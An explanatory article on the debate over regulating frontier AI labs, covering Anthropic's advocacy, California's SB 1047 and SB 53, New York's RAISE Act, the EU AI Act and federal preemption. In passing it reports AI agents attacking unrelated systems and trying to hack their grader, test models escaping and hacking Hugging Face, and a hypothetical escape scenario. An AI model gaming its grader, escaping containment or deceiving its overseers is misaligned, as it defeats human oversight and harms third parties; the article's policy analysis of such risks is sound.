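# Anthropic's calls for stricter AI regulation and the debate over whether frontier labs should govern themselves

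## What frontier labs are and what the dispute over regulating them is about

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies have mostly decided for themselves how to handle the dangers of their models. Most publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks are a form of self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or an industry sets for itself and can change or drop without legal penalty.

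Since 2023 Anthropic has asked governments to replace part of this arrangement with binding law, and in November 2026 it proposed legal limits on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI. Some politicians and companies argue that regulation should stay light. Other critics distrust any rule that a lab has helped to write.

### The risks

AI regulation covers issues ranging from copyright to chatbots for children. The dispute over regulating frontier labs is narrower and mostly concerns four dangers that could become catastrophic.

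One concern is cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that in late 2025 it disrupted the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated with AI, and that in 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview turned up thousands of security flaws nobody had known about in widely used software, including operating systems, web browsers and open-source code. Such findings can help defenders patch software or help attackers break into it.

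Another is biological weapons. In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate that the company and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the difficult steps in causing biological harm, which require specialist expertise and can't be looked up in a textbook (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). The models of the time filled in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two or three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them. He gave the Senate only a coarse summary and offered the details in private. There are good reasons not to publish those details, but withholding them left the public relying on a lab's word about the danger of its own product, a problem that recurs throughout the dispute.

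Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The case that worried Amodei most in 2026 involved a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Amodei recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears a more capable swarm that is equally misaligned.

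The last danger is that AI speeds up AI research itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with less and less human involvement. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this was starting to happen across the industry. The same month, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, denied that the fully autonomous version was happening. Yet Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also reported that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. The two companies seem to be describing much the same facts but using the term differently, which matters to anyone trying to write a legal limit on it. The risk also arises before a product goes on sale, through internal deployment, a lab's use of a model for its own work, so a rule that applies only at public release would miss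 it.

### The starting point in 2023

In May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called for more government control of his industry at a Senate hearing. He proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Congress never created the agency. But two years later, Altman called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry, according to *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

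Amodei's testimony of 25 July 2023 was at least as demanding. He wanted tighter control of the supply chain for chips and models, public money for the science of measuring AI systems, and a "testing and auditing regime" under which new models would have to pass safety tests during training and again before release. He told the senators that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Congress has not enacted the tests. In his essay of September 2026, Amodei writes that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. The two statements can be reconciled, since in 2023 he was accepting delay as a side effect of testing and in 2026 he was asking for it as a goal. Still, the testimony shows more willingness to slow down than the essay suggests he had at the time.

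On 21 July 2023, between the two hearings, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight pledges to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test systems before release, partly through independent experts, and share information about risks with governments and each other. They would also protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The other pledges covered reporting vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated content, publishing reports on what models can do, researching social harms, and working on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

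Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them. The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

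These figures measure disclosure, and a company may guard its model weights well without saying how. But outsiders could not tell, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the pledges. Wang and colleagues also quote the July text as covering only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a lab slightly behind its rivals could release a model to which none of it applied. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one.

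Nobody formally cancelled the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had obtained, even after President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order in January 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* recounts that the order had required leading companies to share safety test results with the government. The commitments disappeared from Anthropic's website in March 2025, but People of Color in Tech (2025) quoted co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the removal was unintentional and that Anthropic still followed them.

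### Five degrees of regulation

The proposals and laws in this dispute fall roughly on a scale, from promises to direct control over the speed of the work.

1. Voluntary commitments. A company makes a promise and faces no legal penalty for breaking it. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, described in NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*, invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release.
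2. Transparency laws. Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, but the state cannot stop a model. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is an example.
3. Mandatory outside testing. The law obliges a lab to admit a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the lab that tests models or checks safety practices. Illinois's approach, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, adds compulsory third-party audits to the kind of transparency rules that California and New York have.
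4. Blocking power. A government has legal authority to forbid or reverse the training, internal use or release of a model. The licence that Altman proposed in 2023 would have conferred it, since the agency could have withdrawn the licence.
5. Legal limits on the pace of development. The law restrains how fast capabilities grow, so that safety work can keep up, which Amodei calls pacing. His proposal for "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put forward that November, is the clearest example.

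A law at any of these levels must also specify whom it covers. Legislators often use a compute threshold, which brings a model or its developer under the law if training used more than a set amount of computation. Oversight at the same level can also vary in strength. For example, an outside evaluator might visit once before a release or work as an embedded evaluator, with continuing access inside the lab roughly like an employee's.

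Much of the dispute is about whether outsiders should only test AI models or also have the power to block their release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, cited people familiar with Altman's message in reporting that he was in Washington in June 2026 asking Congress to pay for more government testing of AI and to reject any requirement for government approval before release. The distinction matters because a government that can only test has to persuade the company to hold back a model it finds dangerous.

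Anthropic's demands started high on this scale, and the company then lobbied for less for some time before returning to the original level. In 2023, its chief executive, Amodei, testified in favor of tests that models must pass before release, which already amounted to blocking power. The laws Anthropic says it later supported, such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly require less, though that may only reflect what legislatures were willing to pass.

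### Three positions

Of the labs, Anthropic has argued most persistently that binding rules are necessary. It reasons that a technology moving this fast "should not be governed by the industry alone", and that only governments can set rules with the force of law for every company at once. OpenAI adopted a version of this position in September 2026, when Lehane conceded that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" and called for mandatory national requirements for the few companies building the most capable systems. Days later he backed parts of a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. Democratic leaders, whose party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have also called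 for legislation, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

The second position is that regulation should be limited and the labs should largely police themselves. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and most Republicans in Congress have followed him. At the May 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, credited America's lead in the internet economy to the light rules of the 1990s. He warned that even government guidance on best practice would burden companies whose engineers can build AI responsibly without it. People in this camp often favour preemption, a federal law or policy that overrides state laws on the same subject. They have not welcomed Amodei's latest requests either. The article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative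 *National Review*, reports that his proposals met a chilly reception outside his own company.

A third group objects to the labs writing the rules, whatever the rules contain. After Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026, the technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) complained in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* that the company was "trying to write its own laws", and he urged readers to reject the plans of every AI firm. In November a broad coalition signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". That is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules, or the regulator, to serve its own interests.

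This objection is about who writes the rules, so people can hold it along with either of the other two views. The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for AI to go faster. People who want strict rules do not necessarily approve of Anthropic's version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose main concern in writing about AI is safety, took the October draft as a sign that the company would settle for too little. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he would have found the compromise unacceptable even on good terms, and that he did not think the terms were good.

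### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Anthropic came out of an earlier argument about whether a lab could be trusted to put safety first. According to Fortune, Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other OpenAI employees left to found the company in 2020 (other accounts say 2021), partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much weight on commercial products. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests.

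In 2023 Amodei gave the Senate three reasons why Anthropic, a company founded on fear of AI, builds it: the benefits would be profound, abstaining would hand the technology to America's adversaries, and the best defences against powerful AI often require powerful AI. He also argues that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top" in which rivals adopt the safety techniques it publishes. In his account, the company's good practices attract staff, which pushes competitors to match them, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

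Amodei's best example comes from recruiting. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

That is plausible, but it comes from the man whose strategy it supports. Rival labs now have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that the resemblance doesn't show what caused it, because all the labs faced the same pressure from regulators. The scores for the White House commitments don't settle the question either. The six highest went to the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies could have scored highest because they imitated each other or because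 they are large and under close government attention.

Amodei concedes that the theory has a drawback. The race to the top works better for the company in the lead, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Each stronger model that Anthropic releases gives its rivals something to match. He thinks the strategy has proved right overall, and says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. *The MisAnthropic Statement* instead describes Anthropic as a company that warns about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first".

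The recruiting story also suggests a limit to leading by example. A rival can copy a safety test or a published risk report and lose little by it. But a lab that slows down alone falls behind, and by Amodei's own account it then has less power to raise the others' standards. He now looks to governments to bring about that kind of restraint.

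## The first binding laws: California, New York and the European Union

SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious attempt in the United States to restrain frontier labs by law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a much milder transparency law that New York and Illinois then used as a model. The European Union took a different approach, and since August 2026 it has had stronger powers over the labs than any American state. Anthropic eventually supported all these measures, but it backed SB 1047 only after legislators removed parts of it at the company's request.

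### SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. It also covered modified versions of those models if the further training cost more than $10 million. These thresholds excluded university researchers and most start-ups. Because fixed thresholds quickly become outdated, the bill required a state agency to update the definition by 2027 and every year after.

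Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. The bill also would have required safety testing and yearly outside audits, as Moses recounts in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage to infrastructure, and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing it.

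The shutdown duty left the developer in control of the shutdown. It covered training runs and the copies that the developer controlled, so a company that had published its model weights did not have to recall copies from other people's computers. The state could act only by having the attorney general ask a judge to order a halt to a dangerous activity.

The final version of the California bill required only "reasonable care". Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* overstates this by describing the bill as imposing strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. A developer that broke the rules and caused serious harm could owe up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

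Anthropic influenced that final version. In a letter of 23 July 2024, it said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It mainly wanted the bill not to let California enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Labs would instead write their own safety plans, and if a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the lab's plan when deciding whether the lab had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted to drop a proposed new agency for frontier models. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for a regulator to prescribe the details.

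Legislators accepted much of this, dropping the agency and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm had happened. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs (GZERO Media, 2024), though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

The July letter is hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony to the US Senate a year earlier that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. Anthropic could answer that nobody yet knew which tests to require. But the approach it recommended to California relied on the threat of punishment after a disaster, which is least effective against the risks Anthropic emphasizes, where the damage could far exceed what a company could pay.

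OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and that Congress was the right body to deal with AI's risks to national security. Wiener replied that companies would gain nothing by leaving, since the bill covered anyone who did business in the state. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual move according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Elon Musk, who owned a rival lab, said California should probably pass the bill.

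Newsom had warned in May that overregulation could put California "in a perilous position". When he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, however, his main complaint was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied the same strict standards whether a model made critical decisions or did something trivial.

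Taken at face value, the complaint about small models was an argument for a wider law, but the law Newsom signed a year later was narrower. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of its duties applied only to companies with large revenues.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose something better. In their report, they recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government has some means of checking. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

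The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only large ones must publish and follow a safety framework. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under the law.

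The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. The statute leaves the content to the company, which may even weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it must follow the version in force, and that is the main change from self-regulation.

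When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how involved third-party evaluators were. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

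The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Late amendments narrowed the protected group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer in another role who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

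The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation.

An earlier draft was stricter. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that, to meet opponents' concerns, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. OpenAI and Meta were among the companies that lobbied against the bill, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

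Anthropic endorsed SB 53, citing a risk that is also the weakness in its own "race to the top": as models become more powerful, competition could tempt labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The company argued that a legal duty to disclose would remove that temptation for all of them. The argument is sound, but SB 53 required little that Anthropic was not already doing. The legislature noted in the statute that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

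Anthropic wanted some provisions strengthened. It warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, and it asked for more detail about the tests developers run. In December 2025 it became the first major company to publish a compliance plan. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, quotes the company as saying that under the law, a lab's transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

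Critics on the other side thought that SB 53 left out the "verify" in "trust but verify". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law provides no systematic way to find out whether a company follows its framework, so the attorney general has to depend on press reports, insider tips and suspicion. Newsom also seems to have recognized the bill's limits. The group quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

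### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature approved a much stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. They then repealed the whole text and replaced it with a new one, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

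The replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definitions almost word for word, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and does not ban dangerous releases. Fines are now capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final text requires no audits, though some out-of-date accounts, such as the Springfield Business Journal's, say it requires one. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that negotiators removed an audit requirement after months of talks heavily influenced by the industry.

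In some respects New York still goes further than California. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay for it. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements, so it could respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for the legislature. But New York did not copy California's chapter on whistleblowers.

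A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, the law gives the office no power to refuse it on safety grounds, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

California and New York both let a company report under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own, if the state has approved that rule. This partly addresses the complaint that companies will have to file separate paperwork in every state.

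### The European Union

American state laws and foreign ones have begun to resemble each other. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that provisions for safety frameworks, publication of those frameworks, and risk assessments are common to both. The European Union's AI Act differs mainly in what happens when a company's safety measures fall short.

The Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Any company that puts such a model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, although the developer can argue otherwise. The developer of such a model must also notify the European Commission,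 test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show it complies with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral signed all of it. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI, Musk's lab, signed only the safety and security chapter and objected in particular to the copyright chapter.

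The Act still binds Meta and xAI even though they refused to sign. They must show another way of meeting the same duties, and they face the same fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

The Commission could not impose those fines on model developers for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model's availability in Europe or have the company withdraw it. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but left the timetable for general-purpose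 models unchanged.

This is a power to block models, but it covers only one market and applies mainly after release. A lab that keeps a model out of Europe can still train it and use it elsewhere.

### What happens when a model gets out

Suppose a large American lab is testing an unreleased model in February 2027, when New York's law is in force. Staff discover that the model has left the test environment, broken into another company's server and read some files. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small.

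| Law | Must the lab report it? | To whom, and by when | Could anyone order the model stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably | California's attorney general, 72 hours | A court, if the attorney general asked |
| SB 53 | Only if the model deceived the lab and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act | Same test as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | No |
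| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if the Act covers the model | The Commission's AI Office, 5 days | The Commission, for models on the European market |

The answer for California depends on how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Theft of the model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term refers to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. None of these has happened in this example.

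The lab must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that simply exploited a software flaw to get out might not have deceived anyone. The lab makes the first judgement on whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that the incident doesn't, the state may never hear of it.

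A model is not exempt just because it is unreleased, since the incident reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. The break-in might also appear in the lab's next summary of internal risks. If the lab had promised in its framework to report every escape, it would have to do so or risk a fine.

New York shortens the deadline but uses the same definition. SB 1047 would have covered more incidents, because it included cases where a model acted without a user's request and this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured.

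In Europe, the Act's definition of a serious incident also requires serious harm, such as a death, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories to the Code of Practice, however, agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. But the Act mostly covers models that a company puts on the market, and it exempts research and testing before that point, so lawyers could argue about whether it applies to a model that was never released.

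California faced almost exactly this case in 2026. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped onto the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Pho reports that the state concluded the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

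### The first year of enforcement

The clearest allegation of a breach came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, which accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) give the details in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, in which it said it would rate each new model from one to three for its risk in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of people and escape from control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing these ratings for any of them.

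OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its existing practices met regulatory requirements. This defence is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI published a rating and gave Astra the highest one. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not assess at all. If a court found three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

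The dispute also shows an awkward incentive in SB 53, which makes promises harder to break but can also make lawyers reluctant to let a company make them. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. OpenAI was open to the accusation because it had made a specific promise, and a lab with a vaguer framework would have been safer.

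In September the state's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke any law.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reporting system works, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit anything a company calls a trade secret. The Office of Emergency Services will produce its first summary in 2027, and it will not name companies.

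*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the law as a critical first step. Policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, and the law is meant to produce the evidence they need to choose. But the report also concludes that California must strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The July escapes support the second point, because the law did not produce evidence about the kind of event it was supposed to reveal.

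Independence is difficult because few people are experts on this subject. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since moved to Anthropic, and another to the California office that receives the incident reports. One of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

### Anthropic asks the states for more

In July 2026 Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that for the strongest models "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient". He said the laws of 2025 were an important start, but that AI capabilities had since outgrown them. Anthropic had helped pass those laws, and California's had been in force for only half a year.

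By then Anthropic could cite a stronger law. On 6 July Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, SB 315, while much of the rest of the industry opposed it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements because no national standards existed.

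TechNet has a point about standards, but the Illinois audits are meant to do less than its objection suggests. As NYU Stern explains, the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. An auditor at OpenAI could have asked why the promised risk ratings were missing, and would have had access to documents that the Midas Project never saw. Such an audit does not require a company to promise more.

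In California, SB 813 lets the state accredit organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Moses points out that neither requires labs to hire an auditor.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would apply to both the attack on Hugging Face and the break-in imagined above. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law, though Anthropic had listed improvements it wanted when it endorsed the bill a year earlier.

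Newsom also revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, through an executive order of 18 September, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later his administration published recommendations that go beyond SB 1047 in several ways. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set minimum safety standards for every AI company and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also proposes letting the state cap recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown, whereas under SB 1047 the state would have needed a judge to stop a model.

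Anthropic may not welcome all of this. Fernandez told WIRED that the federal government, not the states, should have the right to block an unsafe model, although he called this an evolving conversation. Maxwell Zeff, who wrote the article, also observed that no frontier lab had campaigned as hard in the states on issues voters raise more often, such as jobs, data centres and chatbots' effects on children. Fernandez answered that Anthropic was already talking to state lawmakers about issues other than catastrophic risk.

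California's recommendations still need legislation. Moses notes that new laws there usually take effect the following January, and that a bill can take effect sooner only through special routes such as an urgency clause, which requires approval by two-thirds of the legislature.

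## The fight over barring state AI laws, and the case for limited regulation

Congress could cancel most of these state laws at once through preemption. Republican leaders have tried to do this since May 2025, with President Trump's support. They had not passed a statute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The labs disagree about what Congress should have to enact before it overrides the states.

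### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban covered almost any law aimed specifically at AI, whether it dealt with catastrophic risk or hiring software. It would have removed nearly all such regulation and, as Bullock put it in *AI Federalism* (2025), "replaced it with nothing", since Congress would have supplied no rules of its own.

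The Senate was handling the tax bill through reconciliation, which avoids the usual need for 60 votes but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States that regulated AI would have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors still opposed it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

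One Republican opponent, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, worried that the moratorium would block state laws that protect children online. She agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt more laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night voting session. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the deal failed.

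Amodei had argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June. He called it "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, although he understood the concern that inconsistent state laws could be burdensome or weaken America against China. His main objection was the length of the ban. AI might fundamentally change the world within two years, he wrote, and "in 10 years, all bets are off". He also argued that if Congress stopped the states from acting without a plan of its own, the country would have no state action and no national policy.

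He wanted Congress to require AI companies to publish their policies for testing models and reducing risks, and he accepted that this national standard could then preempt state laws. Until then, he said, states should keep to narrow transparency rules. In mid-2025, then, Anthropic would have accepted a fairly modest federal law in place of state laws.

### The executive order and the national framework

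Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025. The same month, Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Republicans tried to attach the language to the annual defence bill, but that attempt failed too, and Trump signed an executive order instead on 11 December.

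An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and make the states that have them ineligible for part of their federal broadband funding. It also told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

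The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's, which banned "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems and had little to do with frontier safety. But the order also called for a list of laws that might compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That could provide a way to challenge transparency laws such as SB 53, which work almost entirely by compelling disclosure.

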